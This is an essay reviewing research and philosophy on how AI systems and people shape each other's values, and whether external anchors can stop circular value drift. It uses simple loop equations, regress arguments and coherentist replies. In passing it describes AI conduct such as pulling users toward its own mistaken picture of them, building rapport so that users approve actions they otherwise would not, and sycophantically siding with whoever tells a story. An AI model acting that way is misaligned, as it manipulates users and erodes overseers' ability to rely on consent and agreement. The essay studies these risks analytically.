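# External anchors against circular drift when humans and AI shape each other's values

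## How AI and human values shape each other, and what an anchor would do

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. The alignment target is what developers intend a system to serve, such as people's preferences, values or interests, or a set of written principles. The target is hard to maintain because people's values change over time, and widely used AI systems are among the things that change them. A system that keeps updating its target to match people's current values may therefore end up partly matching its own earlier influence. Several proposals try to prevent this with an anchor, a reference point used to limit or judge changes in the target.

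The possible targets for AI alignment can conflict even in simple cases. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adopts a list of targets that the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew up in 2020: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's choices show), informed preferences (roughly, what the person would choose knowing more), interests or well-being, and values. Someone who tells a video app to play one more episode at two in the morning has given an instruction and revealed a preference, but has probably acted against their own interests.

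### Preferences, attitudes and values

Psychologists distinguish between preferences, attitudes and values. A preference is a comparison between alternatives, such as tea over coffee. An attitude is a judgement about a particular object, such as nuclear power or a neighbour. Values are broader than either. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory psychologists use most, treats them as beliefs about desirable goals. According to *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022), they hold across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ranked by importance, in an order that differs from person to person. Schwartz's list of ten values includes security, benevolence and hedonism.

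Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, distinguish values from other criteria using the example of choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. You want the restaurant to be open and to allow some intimacy, but only the wish for intimacy expresses a value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude on similar grounds that preferences are only proxies. People construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about these but are not what an AI should ultimately serve.

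Common training methods ignore the distinction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the AI toward answers that the second model scores highly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) objects that the method treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. The annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training reduced their judgements to a single reward signal.

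If an AI's recommendation changes which restaurant you prefer, you can still judge the recommendation by whether the restaurant has the intimacy you wanted. If the AI changes how much you care about intimacy, you lose that check. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers, from short-term wants through goals and identity to values, and changes in the lower layers may spread to the higher ones. The paper collects evidence that acting on a preference can alter it. After making a choice, people often rate the chosen option higher, mostly where their initial preference was weak or uncertain, and repeated actions can become commitments. A long run of small choices made at an AI's suggestion could therefore plausibly change someone's values without anyone ever arguing about values.

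### Why a fixed target goes out of date

The simplest policy is to choose a target once and keep it. Much current training does this by default, because developers collect human judgements at one time and the finished system keeps following them, even as values and circumstances change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points to views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common decades ago and that many people would now reject. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of environmental sustainability, which an AI may have to rank higher as public awareness and regulation change.

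How quickly a snapshot becomes outdated depends on what it records. Values are fairly stable. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. For each person, they correlated the ranking of nine values at the start with the ranking at the end, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. The average was 0.61, ranging across generations from 0.48 for Millennials to 0.64 for Baby-boomers. Even these figures probably overstate the change. Across the whole sample, scores on single values correlated at only 0.53 on average when measured one year apart, and still at 0.44 when measured twelve years apart. Most of the difference appeared within a year, which looks more like noise in people's answers than a change in their values.

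Large events have less regular effects. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reviews a study in which the values of Turkish youth became more individualistic and competitive within six years, and another that found no significant shift in Central and Eastern Europe five or six years after communism collapsed. Migration markedly changed the values of Poles who moved to Britain. So a snapshot of values can work reasonably well for some years and then fail for particular groups, and nobody can tell from the snapshot when that will happen.

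### Why a dynamic target may follow the AI

The obvious fix is a dynamic target, which developers or the system itself update as human values change. An assistant with a memory already does something like this when it revises its picture of a user after each conversation. But while the AI learns from human values, those values also change as people use AI. We call this two-way process the loop.

A simpler relative of the problem in machine learning is performative prediction, in which making a prediction changes the reality it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of automated credit scoring, where customers rearrange their finances to suit the scoring model until it no longer works. Großmann extends the idea to alignment and calls it performative target shift, in which an AI's actions influence the preferences and values by which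 people will later judge it. Großmann's example is that widespread interaction with AI systems may gradually make people more accepting of AI agency, so that an AI that acts on its own initiative will count as better aligned than it would have before.

The second case is worse because the error is harder to detect. A bank finds out that its scoring model has gone wrong when borrowers stop repaying, since the model cannot change whether a loan was repaid. When the standard of judgement itself has shifted, the AI scores well on the new standard, and there is no independent fact like repayment to reveal the error.

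A small version of the loop is easy to observe when people evaluate a language model's outputs, because they change their standards as they go. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites work by Shankar and colleagues, who call this criteria drift. The change may be an improvement, since seeing examples helps people work out what they want, but it means that their standards are not independent of the outputs they are judging.

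For the purposes of anchors, drift is change in values that the loop produces and that nothing outside the loop corrects. Changes caused by ageing, migration or an economic crisis are not drift, and neither is every change that involves an AI. Someone who learns from a chatbot how factory farms operate, checks the facts, argues with friends about it and gives up meat has had plenty of opportunity for outside correction. Drift also doesn't require a manipulator, since a loop can change people's values a great deal without anyone intending it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. A survey before and after would record the same shift in all these cases, so the size of a change doesn't show whether it is drift.

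### The loop in two equations

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give the loop a mathematical form that reduces to something one can work by hand. Put a person's values on some question at a point V on a line. Let 0 stand for "I want to make my own major decisions" and 1 for "I am happy to leave them to software". Let M be the AI's picture of where the person stands. In every round, both move at once:

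V changes by a(M − V)

M changes by b(V − M)

The rate b measures how quickly the AI updates its picture of the person. The rate a measures how strongly the AI draws the person toward that picture. The AI has this influence because it fits its suggestions and wording to the kind of person it takes them to be.

Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 (chosen for easy arithmetic), and V starts at 0 and M at 1. The person wants to decide for themselves, but the AI starts with a wrong guess, perhaps because its training data came from other people. After one round, V is 0.3 and M is 0.9. After two, V is 0.48 and M is 0.84. The gap between V and M shrinks by two fifths each round.

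One can find the end point without running the rounds. Multiplying the change in V by b gives ab(M − V), and multiplying the change in M by a gives ab(V − M). These cancel, so the sum bV + aM never changes. It starts at 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Once V and M meet at a common value x, the sum equals 0.4x, so x = 0.75.

The person's values have moved three quarters of the way to the AI's mistaken first guess. Yet the gap between V and M, the natural measure of alignment, is now zero.

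In general, the meeting point is (bV + aM)/(a + b), where V and M are the starting values, so it depends only on those values and the two rates. If the rates are swapped, so that the AI learns quickly and influences weakly, the pair settles at 0.25. Faster learning therefore reduces the error, but some remains as long as a is above zero.

The loop also doesn't return to its earlier values after a shock. Suppose that after the pair has settled at 0.75, a passing enthusiasm pushes V up to 0.95. V then falls part of the way back, M rises, and both settle at 0.80. Nothing in the equations pulls them back to 0.75, so the next shock starts from 0.80. Random shocks in opposite directions partly cancel, but the typical distance from the starting point still grows in proportion to the square root of the number of shocks.

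### Adding an outside point

Tomašev and colleagues add a term that pulls the person toward a point E outside the pair. With a pull of 0.1, V changes by a(M − V) + 0.1(E − V) in each round, while M changes as before. In this example, E = 0, and the values again start at V = 0 and M = 1.

| Round | V, loop alone | M, loop alone | V, with pull to E | M, with pull to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
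| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The person still drifts at first, as far as 0.56, but then both V and M move slowly back toward 0. The remaining distance takes about 33 rounds to halve, because M lags behind and keeps pulling V up. The starting position no longer affects where the pair ends, and the effect of any single shock fades.

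The person's return looks like a correction because E happens to equal their starting value. If E were 1, the same pull would move them all the way to the AI's wrong guess, further than the loop alone would have. The equations show how an outside point can be useful, but they don't determine which point to use.

An anchor is whatever supplies E. Tomašev and colleagues take E as given. In their model, it is the "optimal" set of values for current social and material conditions, and people move toward it as they learn from how well their values serve them. They concede that their model gives no way to distinguish adaptive changes in E from harmful ones, such as an erosion of human rights protections. Assuming E is reasonable for their purposes, but the dispute is about where E comes from and what justifies its influence on values.

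The proposed anchors fall into three kinds. A procedural anchor fixes how people may form or approve their values but leaves the content open, so E is wherever the procedure leads, such as the conclusion of a citizens' assembly. A substantive floor fixes some content that no change may breach, such as a list of rights, so it is more like a limit on the line than a point on it. A criterion of legitimate change separates acceptable from unacceptable ways for values to change. For example, Kanwal and Tran ask that people's values develop in a way that is coherent, reflectively endorsed, well informed, protected from manipulation and empowering.

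An anchor of any kind has to stay outside the loop, and Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways E can become part of it. First, E can move with the population, because institutions and norms adapt to what most people think. If AI has shaped what they think, it indirectly shapes E too. Second, people may learn about E through the AI. Suppose half of what the person in the example takes to be the outside world is really the AI's picture M. The pull toward E then drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and the pull toward M rises from 0.3 to 0.35. If everything the person learns about E comes through the AI, the pull toward E is zero, even if E is sound.

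## The argument that every anchor is a hidden fixed target or needs another anchor

Anyone who proposes an anchor has to decide whether it can change. A sceptic can object to either answer:

1. People use an anchor to limit or judge changes in a dynamic target.
2. The anchor is either exempt from revision or open to it.
3. If it is exempt, it constrains the target whatever people come to value. The target was then fixed all along, one level up, and can go out of date like any other fixed target.
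4. If it is open, some revisions will be improvements and others will be drift, so something has to tell them apart.
5. If the anchor itself does this, the reasoning is circular. An anchor that has already drifted will approve more drift.
6. If something else does it, that is a further anchor, and step 2 applies to it in turn.
7. So every anchor is a hidden fixed target, a circle or the start of an endless series.

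Suppose a company updates its assistant to match users' values, within limits set by a list of principles. If nobody may rewrite the list, the opinions the company held when it wrote the list bind everyone later. If a panel of users may rewrite it, the assistant may already have influenced the panel's values. The company could admit only people the assistant hasn't influenced, but then somebody has to decide what counts as influence.

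### The ancient version and what a machine changes

The argument comes from a puzzle usually credited to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic of about the first century. If you ask someone why they believe something, then why they believe the reason they gave, and so on, either the reasons never end, they return to one already used, or the person stops at an unsupported assumption. Agrippa's school concluded that we should suspend judgement.

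An AI system in use can't suspend judgement, because it is always acting on some target. Refusing a request is also an act, and it has downsides for whoever made the request. The system is also finite, so its checks stop somewhere, whether or not anyone has justified stopping there. In practice, the system always rests on some unjustified assumption, and the disagreement is about which assumption to use and who chose it.

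The circle is also worse here than in Agrippa's puzzle, because an AI acting on a target can change the people whose approval is supposed to justify the target. My belief that a bridge is safe, by contrast, doesn't change the engineer's calculations I cite to support it. The circle here is a causal process that continues even if nobody states the circular argument.

In another respect, the requirement on anchors is weaker than Agrippa's, because an anchor has to stay fixed but doesn't have to be justified. The rule "Never help anyone rig an election" limits a system equally well whether or not a philosopher has proved it. An unsupported assumption can therefore be a good anchor. If using the AI changes how people interpret a principle, that principle can be a poor anchor even if it is well argued.

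*A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026), a conference talk, finds the same structure in agents that repair their own faults. Such an agent has to assess its performance against a benchmark. That assessment can also be wrong, so the agent has to assess its assessments, and no finite system can work through all the levels. The talk considers four ways to stop: rely on feedback from the environment, treat some capacities as basic, tolerate imperfect repair, or accept a weaker idea of self-repair. Each has a drawback. Feedback from the environment often works for a programming agent, because the code runs or it doesn't, but there is no such test for a change in someone's values.

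### Preferences about preferences

The problem arises as soon as we look past people's current preferences. The usual method is idealization, which replaces what people want with what they would want under better conditions. Franklin and colleagues say these conditions typically include rational reflection, full information, freedom from pressure and enough time. But the conditions are themselves meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences should count.

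Not everyone shares them. Franklin and colleagues note that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Consider someone who wants to leave a secure job whenever music moves them, but wants to keep it whenever they work through their finances. An AI that treats the second state as the ideal one has already decided that this person's true preference is to keep the job.

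After years in the loop with an assistant that lays out every decision as a list of pros and cons, this person may come to think that good thinking looks like this. Their preferences about jobs have changed, and so has their idea of the conditions under which to judge those preferences. If we idealize them by their new standard, their idealized self will approve of the new preferences.

One could again appeal to a higher level of preference. Franklin and colleagues treat the wish to have consistent ethics as a third-order preference, since it bears on how people settle conflicts between lower-order ones. But they say a weak meta-preference should not override a strong ordinary preference. This seems right, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each, and that decision expresses a preference of the same kind.

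### The argument in AI research

Spizzirri (2025) makes nearly the same argument against AI alignment in *The Specification Trap*. Developers might specify meta-preferences to settle conflicts between human values, but people's meta-preferences conflict too. According to Spizzirri, appealing to ever higher levels of preference either ends in an arbitrary choice or goes on forever without producing a specification.

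Spizzirri and Großmann both raise objections to the idea that developers could specify a procedure for reaching values and leave the values themselves open. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that people construct moral truths by rational procedures, which suggests giving an AI the procedure. Spizzirri objects that Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas disagree radically about what such a procedure produces, and that no record of human behaviour can show whose version is correct. Even an agreed procedure might give different results in a world that AI has transformed. Großmann responds similarly to Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a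 fair process.

Other proposals face the same objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would align each system with norms suited to its social role, such as assistant, and have all relevant stakeholders negotiate those norms. Someone must still decide who the relevant stakeholders are and what counts as agreement. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* considers AI systems whose own aims change during their lifetime. Designers would create a "meta-function" that guides the aims to an equilibrium in which the system's behaviour fits human values, instead of specifying the aims themselves. But the designers still choose the meta-function, and human values are still the standard for a good equilibrium, so the standard shifts if use of the AI changes those values.

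Spizzirri also denies that frequent retraining solves the problem, because it only replaces one "dead snapshot" with a fresher one, and the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. This part of the case seems weaker. Fixed targets fail because values and circumstances move away from them, and they usually don't move far in a week. Spizzirri's better point is that an update can change a system's answers without changing the concepts it uses to frame the questions. Spizzirri favours a system whose values form through continuing interaction and which can revise even those concepts, but grants that it is an open question whether anyone can build one. Even if someone does, interaction with people the system has already shaped gives no independent check on how its values develop. Telling development from drift therefore becomes more pressing as systems become more open.

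Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, considers AI systems that make moral decisions affecting us. People disagree about which decisions these systems should make and which methods would produce them, so designers should avoid arbitrary choices. Trying to avoid them leads to a regress like the one philosophers face when they are unsure what to do about moral uncertainty. Robinson finds that existing strategies for the philosophers' problem stop at places that are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, but doesn't regard the regress as fatal and proposes a new strategy for designers. The worry about arbitrariness is narrower than the worry about drift. If a developer picked a stopping point by lottery, it might never drift, but people who would have picked another would have good reason to complain.

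### A fixed anchor need not be a fixed target

The sceptic's third step, from "the anchor is fixed" to "the target is fixed", doesn't follow, because whether a fixed anchor also fixes the target depends on what the anchor holds constant. A country can keep the same amendment procedure for two centuries while its laws on marriage, property and voting change radically. Some constitutions also let people amend the amendment procedure itself.

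Fixed content is a value or rule that must stay in the target. A fixed procedure is a set of steps that any change must go through, such as a vote. A fixed standard is a test that any change must pass, such as whether the people affected can still contest it. Somebody has to judge whether a change passes that test.

The target for an assistant that helps people manage an illness, for example, has to specify whether the assistant may make small decisions without asking, whether it may withhold news that it expects to upset the patient, and whether it may tell the patient's family what the patient has told it. With a yes or no to each, there are eight possible targets.

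| Anchor | Targets left open |
|---|---|
| Procedure: any change needs a two-thirds vote of patients | 8 |
| Standard: patients must be able to find out about and contest every decision made for them | 6 |
| Content: no withholding of news | 4 |
| Content: no withholding, and no decisions without asking | 2 |
| Content: all three answers fixed | 1 |

The standard rules out the two targets that let the assistant both decide without asking and withhold news, because it could then hide its decisions.

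Suppose that years of use gradually lead patients to answer yes to all three questions, only because they have got used to it. The vote stops this only while more than a third of them still object. The standard blocks it even if everyone agrees, and so does each rule that fixes content. But these anchors would also block the same target if patients had reached it for excellent reasons, such as seeing how much distress some kinds of news cause to people who can do nothing about it. An anchor that excludes a target blocks it whether people would reach it through drift or for good reasons. At the bottom of the table, the anchor protects completely against drift but leaves nothing open, so the sceptic is right that it is a fixed target.

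Counting the targets an anchor excludes is a crude measure, because it matters which ones they are. An anchor that excludes only disasters has very little downside. The trade-off is a problem when people don't know in advance which changes they will later have reason to want, since the anchor may exclude them.

The table also makes procedures look more neutral than they are. It shows a simple majority vote and a two-thirds vote both leaving all eight targets open. But if 60 per cent of patients want a change, it passes under a simple majority rule and fails under a two-thirds rule. So Spizzirri and Großmann are right that choosing a procedure is a substantive choice, which can settle the outcome in a particular case. Unlike a fixed target, though, it doesn't settle every later case in advance.

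Standards have a different weakness, because their application can change while the words stay the same. Spizzirri gives the example of an AI trained to get consent before it takes important actions. At the time of training, consent means explicit approval. Later the system becomes good at building rapport, and users approve things they would never have approved without that relationship. The system still gets explicit approval, but the approval no longer shows what it once did. Similarly, the patients' right to contest decisions could remain but go unused if they came to trust the assistant so completely that none of them ever looked at its decisions. A standard of this sort isn't a hidden fixed target, since the verdicts under it can change, but the AI may be what changes them.

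### Whether an endless series of anchors does harm

The sceptic also argues that a revisable anchor needs a further anchor, and so on without end. Some philosophers accept circularity instead and deny that it is a fault. But an endless series is not obviously harmful if nobody ever has to follow it very far.

A developer might revise an assistant's rules every month, while a public body revises the procedure for making those rules every ten years, and ideas about what makes a procedure fair change over generations. Every level is open to revision, but in any given month the upper levels barely change, so people can use them to judge changes lower down. The sceptic can fairly say that no level has a final justification, but the arrangement may still limit drift.

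Rare revision protects a level only if revising it is also difficult. Otherwise, the arrangement can fail if somebody targets a level that nobody is watching. For example, a company that can't get a rule past a public panel may find it easier to change how the panel selects its members, and then the rule passes by the proper procedure.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* instead proposes an AI that learns at every level and treats none as certain. No level has a perfect measure of success, so no feedback counts as absolute. People can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, so what the system learns at one level has to inform the others. Otherwise the higher levels stay so uncertain that learning at the lower ones becomes almost impossible. This answers the demand for a final level quite well. But when humans and AI shape each other's values, sharing what is learned across levels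 means that feedback the AI has already influenced will inform the higher levels too.

The loop equations offer a rough test of whether slow revision is enough. Keep the earlier rates and starting points, with the person's values V and the outside point E at 0 and the AI's picture M at 1. Now make the anchor revisable, so that E follows the person's values at a rate c:

E changes by c(V − E)

The sum V + 3M + (0.1/c)E stays constant because the changes in its terms cancel. It starts at 3, so V, M and E meet at 3/(4 + 0.1/c).

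| Rate c at which E follows V | Where values settle |
|---|---|
| 0 (never revised) | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| No outside point | 0.75 |

Slow revision greatly reduces drift. At a rate of 0.01, the person ends up 0.21 from where they started, compared with 0.75 in the loop alone. But the 0.21 shift is permanent, because E has moved to the same place and no longer pulls anyone back.

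A further anchor, F, can reduce the drift again. Suppose F pulls E by 0.01 of the gap in each round and follows E at only 0.001. If F starts at 0, values settle at 0.03. Two levels of anchor therefore remove most of the drift, and a third would add little. But if F starts at 1, the person ends up at 0.90, further than the loop would have taken them with no anchor. The more slowly a level moves, the more its starting point matters, so the sceptic's complaint about fixed targets still applies to some degree.

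The anchored loop pulls back good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose everything starts at 0, E's rate stays at 0.01 and F is left out. The person then concludes, for excellent reasons, that their values should be at 1, and moves there at once. The AI's old picture and the old anchor pull them back, and they settle at 0.07. Without the anchor, they would have settled at 0.25.

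## The coherentist reply that no outside anchor is needed

The sceptic's dilemma treats a circle as a defect, which coherentists deny. They hold that beliefs and values are justified by how well they support one another and need no further foundation. If coherentists are right, people could let a dynamic target change as long as their values, principles and knowledge of the world still fit together, and asking for an anchor outside all of these would be a mistake.

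### Why a circle might be acceptable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that careful coherentists deny that justification runs along a chain. They hold that it belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by contributing to the system. Laurence BonJour defended this position in 1985. It differs from a cruder coherentism in which A supports B, B supports C, and C supports A, which persuades nobody who doubts C. If BonJour's position is correct, the regress never starts, because nobody has to find a first belief for the others to rest on.

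The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put into dry dock to start again from the keel. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it. They don't have to stand on the same planks each time, so over a long voyage they may replace the whole ship.

Nelson Goodman made a similar argument about logic in the 1950s. We defend an inference by showing that it follows a rule, and we defend the rule by showing that it gives inferences we accept. Goodman admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous. For example, a rule that lets us generalise from any member of a group to the rest works for copper, because if one piece conducts electricity, other pieces probably do too. But the same rule would let us conclude that every man in a room is a third son because one of them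 is. Nobody accepts that inference, so we tighten the rule. The tighter rule may then count against another inference that used to seem natural.

Nobody has checked logic without using logic, yet few people think we should stop using it. The coherentist can fairly ask why values should have to meet a higher standard.

### One revision, step by step

John Rawls made this method famous in ethics under the name reflective equilibrium. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight describes it as adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other, in light of any relevant arguments and theories. It starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed and calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls called the firmest of these "provisional fixed points", so even they can be given up.

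A narrow equilibrium matches principles to the judgments someone already has, with only minor corrections. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares it to a grammar that describes how a person speaks. If the person's speech changes, a grammar can describe the new speech just as well, so a narrow equilibrium is little use against drift. A wide equilibrium, which Norman Daniels did most to develop, also brings in rival principles, arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

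Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, recalls an example from Rawls in which majority rule conflicts with freedom of conscience. With some details filled in, the revision might go like this:

1. Someone accepts the principle that a law is just if the majority wants it. It fits what they think about taxes and speed limits.
2. They also judge that 80 per cent of a country may not ban the religion of the other 20 per cent. The principle implies that the ban is just, so something has to change.
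3. They check the judgment. If they belong to the minority, they have a stake in it, so they imagine a ban on a religion they dislike. They still think it is wrong.
4. They could simply add an exception for worship. This removes the conflict but gives no reason for the exception.
5. They turn to psychology. People can pay a tax they voted against, but they can't stop believing something because they lost a vote.
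6. This suggests a better principle, on which majorities may settle matters that need a common rule but may not override conscience.
7. The new principle also protects pacifists from conscription, and this person had always thought that pacifists should have to fight. This time they may decide to give up the judgment and keep the principle.

Step 5 adds justification only if the psychology has independent support, a requirement Daniels calls the independence constraint. Someone who believed the psychology only because they already opposed the ban would be counting the same judgment twice.

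### Reflective equilibrium in AI alignment

In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its answers using a written list of principles. Brophy thinks the method's resemblance to wide reflective equilibrium is real but incomplete, because the principles stay the same even when an answer that fits them turns out badly. Brophy also concedes that the designers, not the model, do the reflecting.

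A newer method keeps the one-way arrangement. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to check its draft against whatever principles it receives and revise the draft where it falls short. Developers can then swap in a new list of principles without retraining, but the model has no way to correct the list. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) distinguishes optimization, which looks for the best solution to an objective that somebody has already specified, from reflective equilibrium, which can revise the principles too. The coherentist defence of circles therefore doesn't cover most current training.

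*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) comes closer to Rawls. It proposes that people deliberate about principles together with their application to particular cases, including cases where two principles conflict. The cases would make the principles more specific and show which take priority.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) promises some two-way revision but limits it. Anthropic says it will work with its model Claude to discover things that would change the norms it trains Claude on. But it doesn't want Claude's support for human oversight to depend on Claude accepting the reasons for it, since training may have given Claude flawed values without Claude knowing. A model with flawed values could bring them into perfect equilibrium and find nothing wrong with them.

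### Three standard objections

An old objection to coherentism is that a system of beliefs can be coherent, as a good novel is, without having any contact with the world. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as what someone has just seen. In ethics, background theories provide some of that contact, because a moral judgment that rests on a factual mistake will sooner or later conflict with the facts. This seems right, but it may not catch every change in values, since someone who has come to prefer leaving decisions to software may have every fact correct.

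In one experiment, training more than halved one kind of inconsistency in a small language model without improving its judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had the model argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, judge its own arguments against each other, and learn from the winners. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and it accepted users' framing of a problem more often. The result is only weak evidence against Rawls, because giving the same answer in either order is a very minimal form of coherence, and it is easy to find fault with a small model that grades itself.

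In contrast, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links greater coherence to greater accuracy, both in theory and in experiments on language models. This finding is compatible with the earlier one if coherence mostly amplifies whatever accuracy a system already has.

Critics also point out that several coherent systems may compete. Knight reports that T. M. Scanlon advises tracing where two people's reflections diverged and asking whether either made a worse decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified, and we should accept some pluralism. This is a good answer for two people, but David Copp objects that one person can also reach different equilibria at different times, so the standard drifts with the person. Someone might be in one equilibrium before spending ten years with an assistant and in another afterwards, and we can't determine from coherence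 alone whether the change was drift. We might be able to with Scanlon's method, but only because it involves examining the history of the change.

Catherine Elgin would give initial judgments a presumption in their favour. This would slow drift, but it would also slow a justified conversion, the kind of change that Michael DePaul wants the method to allow.

The third objection, from Richard Brandt, is that holding a judgment firmly doesn't make it credible. A person convinced that morality requires random killing could build a coherent system around that conviction. Knight replies that a committed creationist could also follow scientific procedure and reach unreasonable findings, and we wouldn't blame the procedure. I think this reply successfully defends the method, but it implies that the method needs decent judgments to start from.

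### When agreement is evidence

Formal work on testimony makes precise this need for decent starting points. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds beforehand, and two witnesses who are each right 70 per cent of the time both say yes. If they answer independently, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Given that they agree, the probability that the answer is yes is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. If the second witness just copies the first, they always agree, and the probability stays at 70 per cent.

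When two independent witnesses answer a yes-or-no question and each is right only half the time, their agreement adds nothing. They are both right a quarter of the time and both wrong a quarter of the time, so when they agree they are still right only half the time. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that agreement among independent witnesses can't create credibility if each report has none on its own, contrary to BonJour, who thought that enough agreement could.

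Most real cases lie between independence and copying. Suppose the second witness copies some of the time and otherwise answers independently:

| How often the second witness copies | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| Never | 84% |
| A quarter of the time | 79% |
| Half the time | 75% |
| Three quarters of the time | 72% |
| Always | 70% |

Copying half the time removes nearly two thirds of the benefit of a second witness. More witnesses don't help if they all copy the same source. Ten independent witnesses who all agree would make the claim more than 99.9 per cent likely, but if nine of them copied the tenth, it would still be only 70 per cent likely.

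Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, also proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of sets whose order of likelihood reverses as the witnesses become more reliable. A measure based only on the content of the reports can't reflect that reversal. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, questions several of the assumptions, including what "other things being equal" should hold fixed. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that, on most measures, more coherent sets are usually more probable. A coherentist can accept a guide that is usually right, so the proof does less damage to coherentism than the loss of independence does.

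### Whether people and AI are independent witnesses

Copying goes both ways, since AI learns from people and people consult AI. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested their model on everyday conflicts told from each side. Before the moral training, the model sided with the storyteller in both versions in 45.3 per cent of cases, and training barely changed this. If an assistant would have agreed with your sister had she told it her side, its agreement with you is no evidence that you are right.

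In the loop equations, the person and the AI always end up agreeing, however wrong the AI's first guess was, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. Real people also have friends, books and experiences of their own, so they probably belong somewhere in the middle of the table. How far down is an empirical question.

The loop can also defeat the independence constraint. Suppose someone goes through the seven steps above with an assistant that suggests the judgment, words the principle and summarises the psychology. These look like three separate supports, but they may all come from one source. Huemer notes that a single witness can't make an improbable story much more coherent by repeating it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium, but it warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which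 models produce polished reconciliations while people still disagree.

A person's agreement with an AI can still be evidence that the AI is right, though, even if the AI influenced them. Suppose the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and a person who checks its answers accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. An answer they accept is then about 81 per cent likely to be right (0.63 out of 0.78). Their agreement is evidence because they would have been less likely to agree if the AI had been wrong.

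So the coherentist needs some judgments that the AI didn't supply, or that people tested by means the AI didn't supply, but doesn't need a foundation that nobody may revise. This is a weaker demand than the sceptic's, but it still requires something outside the loop.

### Whether its origin discredits a value

One might distrust a value simply because AI use produced it. Philosophers have debated a similar argument about evolution, which Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate with a pill in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have made you believe it even if it were false. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped our values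 by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

The coherentist reply is that we can correct our values by thinking about them. The philosopher Sharon Street objected in 2006 that we can only assess some values by using others, so if evolution distorted all of them, we are sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". Someone who uses AI-shaped values to judge whether AI has distorted their values has the same difficulty.

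But every value has a cause. People get their values from parents, schools, novels and accidents. If having a cause were enough to discredit a value, the values people held before AI would be discredited too, and there would be nothing to protect from drift. Simon Blackburn, in *Sharon Street claims that quasi-realism is no better off*, argues that Street's reasoning would affect all moral theories. *moral lottery* (2011), a blog post on the debate, endorses the point that nobody could show that evolution gave us true values without assuming some values, and that this doesn't count against our values.

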